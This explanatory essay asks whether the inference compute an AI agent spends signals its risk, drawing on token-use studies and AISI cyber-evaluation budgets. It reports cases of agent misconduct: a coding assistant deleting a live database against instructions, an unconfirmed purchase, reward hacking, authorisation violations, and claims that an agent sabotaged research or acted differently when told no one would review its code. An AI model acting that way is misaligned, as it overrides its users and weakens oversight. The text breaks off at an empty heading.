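# Is the inference compute an AI agent spends a sound signal of its risk?

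## What inference compute, agent risk and a sound signal are

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions. It may run commands, search the web, edit files or hand work to other agents, with little or no human supervision. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Every step an agent takes uses some, and the companies that serve models already measure it for billing. This makes it attractive as a warning sign, because a safety team or a regulator could check it without reading anything the agent wrote. Its usefulness depends on what the measurement includes, which danger is at issue, and what standard a warning sign has to meet.

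### How an agent uses compute

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. If the response calls a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message that calls no tool. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the stop, and can contain hundreds of tool calls.

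Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are roughly a short word or part of one. The prompt for each call includes the history of the run, so it grows with every turn. Suppose the first prompt is 5,000 tokens long and each turn adds 1,000 tokens of the model's writing and tool results. At the fiftieth turn the prompt is 54,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,475,000 tokens in total because it rereads the earlier material at every turn. After a hundred turns the total is 5,450,000, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the number of tokens read by about 3.7.

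This is why agents cost much more to run than chatbots. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems. The average problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single coding question.

The meter counts input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Reasoning tokens are the output tokens in which the model works through the problem before it answers or acts, and their number is the reasoning length. A user can adjust the model's reasoning effort, a setting that influences the reasoning length but does not fully determine it. The user may not be able to read the reasoning itself. Codex, for example, receives a summary and an encrypted copy, which it sends back with the next prompt.

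Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed before. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so the provider can store its work on that text and reuse it at a steep discount. Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even at that discount. Two agents can therefore run up the same bill by behaving quite differently. One may have written pages of reasoning, while the other took many easy turns with a long history. Codex also replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows past a set limit, which lowers the cost per turn even though the task is no easier.

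### From tokens to operations

Tokens measure text. For the computation behind the text there is a rule of thumb, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives as:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Many large models use only some of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the factor of two comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter takes part in per token.

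Processing a million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations on a model with 10 billion active parameters. Processing the same number of tokens on a model with 200 billion takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or twenty times as many.

The rule is rough because it leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the prompt, so the rule undercounts most for agents with long histories. The rule also applies only to tokens that the model processes afresh, not to those it retrieves from a cache. In the fifty-turn example, a perfect cache would cut the tokens read from 1,475,000 to 54,000, and the operations under the rule by a factor of 27. Ranking the same runs by tokens, operations or dollars can therefore give different orders, so anyone who proposes to monitor "compute" has to say which measure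 they mean.

### Budgets, use and parallel runs

A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on a task, and token use is the number it actually uses. A good deal of the evidence depends on this distinction. People choose budgets in advance, so an experimenter can give one agent the same task with a small budget and with a large one, and attribute a systematic difference in behaviour to the budget. Token use is a result of the run, and the count alone isn't enough to tell whether a run was long because the task was hard, because the agent got stuck, or because this particular model writes a lot.

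Compute limits can also distort the relation between compute use and failure. If a run that hits its limit counts as a failure, the longest runs fail by definition. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) allowed models 32,768 tokens per answer and advises researchers to report how many answers the limit cut off.

An agent can use the same total compute in one long run or in many parallel ones, and a token count doesn't distinguish between them. Althoubi used parallel runs, drawing eight separate answers to every problem and taking the most common. Parallel runs share nothing, so each is another independent chance to succeed. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in eight independent runs with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. This is the relevant probability for an attacker who needs only one working break-in and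 can tell when it has worked. Within a single long run, each step builds on the earlier ones, including their mistakes.

### Four things that "risk" can mean

In engineering and law, risk is the likelihood of harm weighted by its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses this definition. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate risk by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, with severity scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

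An agent that commits a minor breach on one task in five scores 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, the same as an agent that commits a grave breach on one task in twenty (0.05 × 1). Few people would be indifferent between them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a good average.

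The product also lumps together things that may have quite separate relations to compute, so it is worth pulling four of them apart.

**Capability** is what an agent can do when it tries, including harmful things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities relative to specific conditions, and available compute is one such condition. An agent that could carry out a serious cyberattack has a dangerous capability even if nobody asks it to.

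**Failure** means that the agent does not accomplish its task. Usually this wastes time and money but harms no one. For example, faulty code fails its tests, or the user sees that the answer is wrong and tries again.

**Misconduct** covers acts that go against the rules or intentions of the people an agent works for, whether or not the task succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Misconduct also includes reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

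**Severity** is how bad the harm is once it happens. It depends largely on what the agent can access. Deleting a test database may take the same command and the same number of tokens as deleting the live one.

Failure is a poor proxy for harm, because a successful run can be harmful. If a criminal uses an agent to steal data, the agent does more damage the more reliably it works. Misconduct can also increase alongside success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments on groups of agents that pass work down a chain of command. In some of these hierarchies, longer chains led to more violations of authorisation even as the agents completed more of their work.

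Pan and colleagues also separate faults in the agent's loop, such as retrying endlessly, from faults of conduct, such as acting without permission. Heavy token use is nearly the same thing as a loop fault, so a token meter ought to catch it. An unauthorised deletion has no such direct link to a high token count.

### What makes a signal sound

A signal of risk should rank bad cases above good ones. The usual score for this is the AUROC, the chance that the signal puts a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three bad runs used 900,000, 600,000 and 300,000 tokens, and four good runs used 800,000, 400,000, 200,000 and 100,000. Pairing each bad run with each good one gives twelve pairs. The bad run used more tokens in nine of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

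A signal with a respectable AUROC can still make a nearly useless alarm if the bad cases are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand involves misconduct, and an alarm catches 80% of those runs but also goes off in 10% of the others. Over 100,000 runs, it will go off 10,070 times, and 80 of those alarms will be correct. Althoubi therefore recommends judging a signal by the decisions it improves. *U-Space* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning length, which is useful in the aggregate but can't settle a single case because the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap too much.

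The link should also hold after controlling for difficulty. Hard tasks take more tokens and go wrong more often, so tokens and errors will tend to rise together even if the extra tokens do no harm. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing answers to the same mathematics question, sorted into five groups by length. On the hardest problems, the shorter answers were more often correct, which the difficulty of the question cannot explain.

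Other signals stop working once confounding factors are controlled for. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's answers to mathematics problems and got an AUROC of 0.807 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Correcting for answer length lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, because the hedging count had been an indirect measure of length.

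The soundness of a signal also depends on whether it carries over to new models and tasks. Althoubi tested answer length as a signal on eight models. The AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open answers, and from 0.521, barely better than guessing, to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Another signal was the probability a model assigned to its own answer. In one model, high values went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A threshold that works for one model could therefore be meaningless for another.

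Last, a sound signal has to stay reliable once people respond to it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and this has already happened with token counts. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard ranking roughly 85,000 workers by token consumption; total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Meta and Amazon had dropped such rankings after staff ran AI tools on useless tasks to raise their rank. A rule that treated high counts as dangerous would instead give people a reason to lower them, which they could do without making any agent safer.

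### Three comparisons

The claim that more compute means more risk can be about models, tasks, or repeated runs of one model on one task. The data of Bai and colleagues allow all three comparisons, and accuracy relates to token use differently in each. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, though Kimi-K2 used the most and was the least accurate. Tasks that used more tokens had lower accuracy. Across repeated runs on one task, where token use still varies a good deal, accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the one with the next fewest, then levelled off.

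The comparisons also serve different decisions. A regulator choosing which models to examine before release needs to compare models. A company choosing which jobs require a human supervisor needs to compare tasks. An operator deciding whether to interrupt an agent already at work can use only the comparison between runs, because the model and the task are fixed.

### The case for compute as a signal

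The main case for using an agent's inference compute as a signal of its risk consists of five claims. They are largely independent, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

1. **More compute gives an agent more capability.** Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on policy, cites work suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much compute in the main phase of training. If this holds for harmful tasks, a large budget makes the same model more dangerous, and laws that look only at training compute will miss the change.

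2. **Longer tasks bring more failures.** Every step is another chance to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

3. **An unusually long run is a run in trouble.** An agent that is stuck retries, rereads and wanders, and all of this costs tokens. On this view token use is a symptom, and the relevant comparison is with other runs of the same model on the same task.

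4. **More reasoning leads to worse conduct.** A model that reasons at length has more room to find a loophole in its instructions, and to construct a justification for using it.

5. **Heavy use goes with high stakes.** People give large budgets to agents that do important work with wide access, and an agent that runs for a long time can take many actions before anyone looks. If so, the severity of the harm an agent might cause should rise with the amount it spends.

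## What an agent's token use reflects

A sceptic could object to all five claims that token use measures how much compute a task took, not how dangerous it was. What a high count indicates depends on its cause. It at least marks tasks an agent is more likely to fail if their difficulty drives token use, but it carries little information about the agent's behaviour if the main cause is the choice of model or the wording of the request. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write or repair software, where researchers can check the results automatically.

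### Rereading and chance

Bai and colleagues provide the most detailed account of token use. Their 500 software problems come from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and they ran each model four times on each problem. All the models used the same scaffold, or harness, which is the program that supplies a model's instructions and tools, manages the history and decides when to call the model again. Differences in token use therefore had to come from the task, the model or chance.

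Input made up most of the tokens. The team estimated that an output token costs about 80 times as much as a token read from the cache. Cached input was still the largest cost, so the agent must have read dozens of tokens for each one it wrote. In one run that the team traced turn by turn, the cost of rereading the history rose slowly, and the sharp jumps came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts. A token count therefore mostly reflects how much material an agent read and how many turns that material stayed in its context. A large codebase can raise the count even if the bug is trivial.

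Token use also varies by chance. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, but typically the highest of a model's four runs used about twice as many as the lowest. The twofold figure is more useful for setting an alarm, because it means a run that uses double the tokens of the last attempt is unremarkable. The spread was also widest on the tasks that used the most tokens, where an alarm would go off most often.

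In the runs that used more tokens, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The extra work brought little benefit. When Bai and colleagues ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell at the highest levels of use. This partly supports the idea that an agent in an unusually long run is struggling, but not every high-token run was full of repetition, and some bugs may require a second look at the same file.

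To recognize an unusual run, an operator also needs to know how many tokens the task normally takes, which is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues had agents inspect each codebase and estimate their token use before starting. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, so they explained at most about 15% of the variance, and every model guessed too low. For two of the models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

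Forecasts of an agent's token use improve once a run is under way. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting program on logs of earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 on software tasks, the program's average error was 144,000 tokens before a run started and 80,000 when it updated its forecast during the run. Part of that improvement is automatic, because less of the run remains to be forecast, but rival methods improved less with the same information. The program's forecasts before the start were slightly worse than the best rival's, on average across all the models and tasks.

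### How much the task explains

SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. If no two tasks shared a rating, 0.32 would mean that the task with the longer estimate used more tokens in 66% of pairs. Token use overlapped heavily between short and long tasks. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

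*More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a far more regular relationship. It compares the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. It covers 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In both sets, the minimum number of tokens followed a power law in human time, meaning that within each set, each doubling of human time multiplied the minimum number of tokens by the same factor. There was still considerable variation around the trend.

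The two findings are compatible because they describe different quantities over different ranges of task size. Bai and colleagues averaged over all runs, including failed and roundabout ones. For each task, AISI kept only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, from any of 11 models on the cyber tasks and 20 on the software tasks, which removes most of the wasted tokens. The repairs in SWE-bench Verified are also fairly similar in size. Only three of the 500 are rated at more than four hours, whereas AISI illustrates its trend with tasks that would take a person anywhere from a minute to a week.

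How strongly token use correlates with human time depends on the range of task lengths compared. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the tokens a task requires are proportional to the time it takes a human, and that detours, bulky files and luck then multiply or divide the count by up to five. A 40-minute task should use four times as many tokens as a 10-minute task, but this noise can easily reverse the order. A 40-hour task should use 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and the noise can shrink that gap by a factor of 25 at most. The correlation would therefore be weak among repairs of similar size but clear across tasks ranging from quick fixes to a week's work.

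It is tempting to use the power law to forecast how many tokens a given job will need. AISI reports an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but without stating which quantity it applies to. Suppose it applies to human time, so that

tokens = c × (human time)ᵇ

with b between 0.7 and 1.0. Going from a minute to a 40-hour week multiplies human time by 2,400, and should then multiply tokens by between 230 and 2,400. The institute's own illustration is much steeper: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. That is a factor of about a million, which would need an exponent near 1.8.

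If the exponent applies to tokens instead, so that human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, the same step multiplies tokens by between 2,400 and about 67,000. That is still less than the millionfold gap between "thousands" and "billions", but those words are loose enough to cover most of the difference. In AISI's experiments with budgets, twenty times the tokens increased task length only about sevenfold, which also suggests that the exponent more likely describes human time as a function of tokens. Until the institute publishes the technical work it has promised, the only safe claim is that longer human tasks need more tokens, and any forecast of how many more would rest on a guess.

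Even so, given this trend, a low token count is evidence against some risks. If an hour of skilled work takes an agent millions of tokens, an agent that has used 50,000 has almost certainly not completed an hour-long break-in. A high count doesn't show that an agent has completed one, because it may have spent the tokens on detours. Even the evidence from a low count is limited, because AISI has tested the relationship only in cybersecurity and software, and expects that the minimum number of tokens a task requires may change as models improve. Some harms, such as deleting a database, also take very little work.

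### Models and scaffolds

Some models use more tokens than others on the same tasks. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues checked whether the models that used more tokens were just persisting with harder problems. They compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed, and the models ranked in much the same order by token use on both sets. The difference therefore comes from the model and appears on easy tasks too.

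The habit also affects how much a model's token use rises when it fails. Models generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed, but the increase was under half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. An alarm set to detect when Kimi-K2 is stuck would therefore miss GPT-5 when it is stuck. Heavy token use also isn't a sign of ability in every field. *GABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse networks of linked data, found that the models which used more tokens didn't systematically succeed more often.

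The scaffold can affect an agent's token use as much as the model does, with little effect on its success rate. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while its success rate differed by less than two percentage points across all three. But GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Almost all the rest was variation between runs.

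Estimates of the scaffold's effect vary a good deal:

| Comparison | Tasks | Largest difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 642 | about 2×, tokens per solved task |
| Shandong University | nearly 500 | 3×, cost per task |
| Golev | 50 | 40×, tokens per solved task |
| Weinberger and Hozez | 24 | 30×, cost per success |

In *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, Dickson (2026) reported the Shandong result, which comes from five models in three scaffolds. On the hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered which problems the agents solved about as often as simply rerunning them did. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) found pass rates within eight percentage points of each other despite the fortyfold gap in tokens. The comparisons with the most tasks found the smallest effects, so a factor of two or three is probably a better guide to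 ordinary practice than a factor of 40. But the scaffolds also differed, and some are wasteful by design. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found that one of their two scaffolds sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with every call as the other and took two to seven times as many turns.

### The wording of the request

Weinberger and Hozez also changed the instructions while keeping the task, model and scaffold the same. When asked to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best, six models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens. In the follow-up test, the agents succeeded 95.2% of the time with this instruction and 96.5% without it. Repeating the task description word for word had almost no effect on cost, so the increase came from the work requested rather than the length of the prompt.

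The extra tokens often added little. Agents told to think deeply wrote up to 2.2 times as much reasoning text, but a judge who didn't know which instruction each agent had received found no more hypotheses, evidence or checks in the typical run. The 213 runs with the most needless checking cost about 18 times as much as the typical run without any, and they succeeded no more often.

Even telling an agent what its work is for can change how many tokens it uses. In late November 2026, posts on X accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging machine learning research. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) tested the simpler question in its title by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same tasks with different descriptions. In the plain condition, the agent received only the task. In the second, it was also told that its code would become training data for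 a new model. In the third, it was told both this and that no human would review the code.

One task was to find a bug that Du had planted in a training script. The number of turns rose by 19% across the three conditions, from 4.8 to 5.7, while the time and the quality of the repair stayed the same. The other was to rewrite parts of a program to run faster on GPUs. The quality of this code fell by 25% in Du's first experiment, but the drop was smaller and statistically inconclusive in a larger rerun.

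The updated study in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) covers 855 sessions. With an hour allowed for each session, about nine in ten of the rewritten programs passed under every description. The agent that expected no review took 22% more turns and 25% longer than the agent with the plain task. The first experiment had stopped sessions after 20 minutes, which affected the conditions unevenly, so the time limit may have caused some of the apparent loss of quality.

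Du counted turns, not tokens, and because an agent rereads its history, tokens can rise faster than turns. In the earlier example of a fifty-turn run, 22% more turns would raise the tokens read from 1,475,000 to 2,135,000, about 45%. Du suggests that the agent may have spent more time checking its work, but leaves the mechanism open. Someone who already suspected sabotage could take such a jump in tokens as confirmation, but the token count would be the same under either explanation.

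### Reasoning effort

Users can also deliberately raise the token count with the reasoning-effort setting, though researchers disagree about what the setting does. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of short reasoning problem. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of reasoning tokens at every setting. On the other problems, the setting changed the number somewhat, but the effect was small compared with the differences between kinds of problem. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting caps how much a model can reason, while training determines how much of that allowance it uses.

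*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes effort as something close to a fixed multiplier on cost. Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models, including as agents, and looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. If the effort setting were only a cap, easy tasks would cost about the same at every level, because the agent would finish well below the cap. But on one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting tested, and the number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case across all the models and tasks, the highest effort cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

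The researchers' evidence is better for agents, although they ran each agent task only once per setting. A model has little more to do on a short arithmetic problem, whereas an agent can always run another test. The researchers found that agents on higher settings checked their own work more heavily, which adds turns as well as reasoning. The ceiling may still describe short, single answers fairly well.

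Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably lower the count either. On tasks it could solve at any setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. Repeated reading used more than the model saved on reasoning. A monitor that counted only reasoning tokens would have recorded these runs as using the least compute.

### Tokens, dollars and operations

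An example with real prices shows how much the choice of unit matters. Weinberger and Hozez write the bill for a run as a sum over all its calls:

cost = Σ (p₁ × fresh input + p₂ × cache reads + p₃ × cache writes + p₄ × output) + tool charges

Each p is the provider's price for one type of token. For GPT-5, Bai and colleagues give $1.25 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output, with no separate charge for cache writes. The table below applies these prices to three invented runs. Runs A and B use a model with 100 billion active parameters. Run C uses one with 20 billion, and each of its prices is a fifth of those above. The operation counts follow the earlier rule of thumb, so they exclude cached input.

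| Run | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Total tokens | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 3,120,000 | $0.70 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| B | 300,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 460,000 | $1.11 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| C | 5,000,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 5,500,000 | $0.78 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |

From highest to lowest, the runs rank C, A, B by tokens; B, C, A by cost; and B, A, C by operations. Run C costs more than run A even though run C's model is five times cheaper per token. Bai and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Lingjiao Chen and colleagues call this the price reversal phenomenon, where reasoning models with lower prices can cost more to run because they use more tokens. Under a rule written in dollars, the same run could also be classified differently after a provider changed its prices.

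### Tracing a count to its cause

Suppose a company knows only that one of its agents used four million tokens on a job. If its agents do everything from one-line fixes to projects that would take a person weeks, the best guess is that the job was large, because the tokens these tasks require vary far more than anything else that affects the count. If all the jobs are repairs of about an hour, the count mostly reflects the model, scaffold and effort setting, which the company chose, and the wording of the request, which it can look up.

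A difference in token use reflects how the runs went only when all of these factors are the same, and even then a twofold difference is ordinary chance variation. To learn anything about an agent's behaviour from the count, the company would have to record the settings with it and compare each run with others of the same job. A run at ten times the usual figure would then stand out, but the company would still have to read the log to find out whether the agent had been stuck in a loop or had checked its work with unusual care.

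## Does a larger compute budget make an agent more dangerous?

Experiments that give the same agent a small token budget and then a large one now supply the best argument for treating compute as a sign of danger:

1. A larger budget lets an agent do harder things.
2. Some of those things are dangerous.
3. So a larger budget makes an agent more dangerous.

The evidence for the first premise is good, especially in cybersecurity, where the second premise is also easiest to defend. The conclusion follows when the model and setup stay the same. It doesn't follow that an agent with a larger budget is more dangerous than a different agent with a smaller one, or that a run with a small budget is safe.

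### Raising the limit

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of the first premise. The team, based mainly at AISI, ran six models on five sets of tasks, with budgets mostly far above the usual ones. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, all run in the same scaffold and at high reasoning effort. Adding AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models were run on all seven. The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on the shortest tasks to 100 million on the longest.

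An agent can't use a large budget if it can't keep track of a long run or has only one chance to answer, so the team removed both obstacles. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, although a separate model ended the run if the agent gave much the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it received feedback on whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. Each model made five runs per task under each feedback condition.

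The table gives the average gain from the top of the usual range of budgets to the team's limit, with both feedback conditions combined.

| Benchmark | What the tasks are | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
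| TerminalBench | jobs on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | repairs to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differ partly because the starting budgets differ. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks are already large, and raising them further added little. But AISI reports that raising a smaller budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on the same benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable in the table because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

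The scoring rule also affects how to interpret these numbers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success once it produced a right answer, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Under this rule, the measured success rate can't fall as the agent uses more tokens. When the team scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

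The curves therefore show what someone could get out of an agent if they could recognise a success. A patient asking for medical advice usually can't, but an attacker usually can, because a break-in either works or doesn't. The generous rule is therefore about right for the dangerous case.

### Budgets for break-ins

AISI's main cybersecurity test consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken into a practice system by retrieving hidden text. McFadyen and colleagues analysed 71 of these tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit.

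AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. The first of those doublings takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes 25 million, so each further point takes more tokens than the one before.

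Even at the limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which many individuals could afford. Evaluators spend more because they have to repeat such runs over many tasks and models.

Time horizon is another measure of the effect. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, without retraining, increases the best models' 80% time horizon on capture-the-flag tasks from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours. For one recent model a little behind the best, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

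Capture-the-flag tasks are narrow, while a real intrusion takes many steps in sequence. AISI tests models on such sequences in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours by AISI's estimate. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased models' progress by up to 59%. The best model in that round of tests, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 15.6 of the 32 steps at about £65 per attempt, according to the summary site *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. If the 59% gain belongs to this model, it completed about 9.8 steps on the smaller budget, and ten times the tokens added about six more.

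Partial progress is an imperfect measure of danger because an attack that stalls halfway may do no damage. For complete attacks, the budget acts more like a threshold. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator had stopped every run at 10 million, they would have correctly reported that no model completed the attack, but readers would have underestimated what the models could do.

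### Capability as a curve over compute

AISI concludes that an agent's capability is a curve over compute and that a single score is one point on it. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound. The compute budget also affects estimates of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the best models' time horizon in cybersecurity was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens. A 60% steeper slope would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

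The trend steepens because newer models make better use of a large budget. According to AISI, until late 2025 extra budget mostly made tests more expensive, because models lost track of where they were or couldn't recover from a failure. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A regulator who knew that an agent had a budget of 50 million tokens could therefore have inferred little about its danger in early 2025, but could infer a good deal more now.

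An evaluator still has to stop somewhere. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets: the smallest budget at which a test shows what a model can do, found by checking whether the hardest task it can solve has stopped getting harder as compute increases. McFadyen and colleagues use a related check on the score itself, which measures how steep the curve still is at the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

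The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the team treats anything below one point as weak growth. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks by 25 million tokens and 41% by 50 million. Doubling the tokens is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a one-point gain works out to 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The curve is still rising, and the budget was too small. For its growth to count as weak, the model would have to gain less than about 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens.

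A curve that has levelled off can belong to a harmless model or a capable one. On The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving and two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, appears to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the steps. Only the height of the curve distinguishes the two. A curve can also flatten because the scaffold handles long histories badly, in which case a better scaffold would make it rise again.

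### Why the slope differs between tasks

HealthBench is the clear exception to the first premise. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large barely raised them. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether a break-in succeeded, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

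The feedback experiment gives this explanation some support. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each one was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, this feedback had no statistically clear effect on success. One would expect this if agents with access to code can already get much of the same information themselves.

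The HealthBench results are harder to explain by a lack of feedback alone, because McFadyen and colleagues found no clear benefit from supplying it. Their other possible explanations are that the questions depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, that the automatic grader can't detect further improvement, and that the scaffold suits the task badly. Whether an agent can check its answers probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks, but the experiment varied only the feedback the agent received, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

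The slope measured on break-ins is therefore evidence only about break-ins. They suit an agent unusually well because it can try something, see at once whether it worked, and easily try again. A harmful project whose results take weeks to arrive, or can only be judged by a person, would give the agent much less feedback. Extra tokens might then add little, and a large budget would be weak evidence of danger.

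### From harder tasks to dangerous ones

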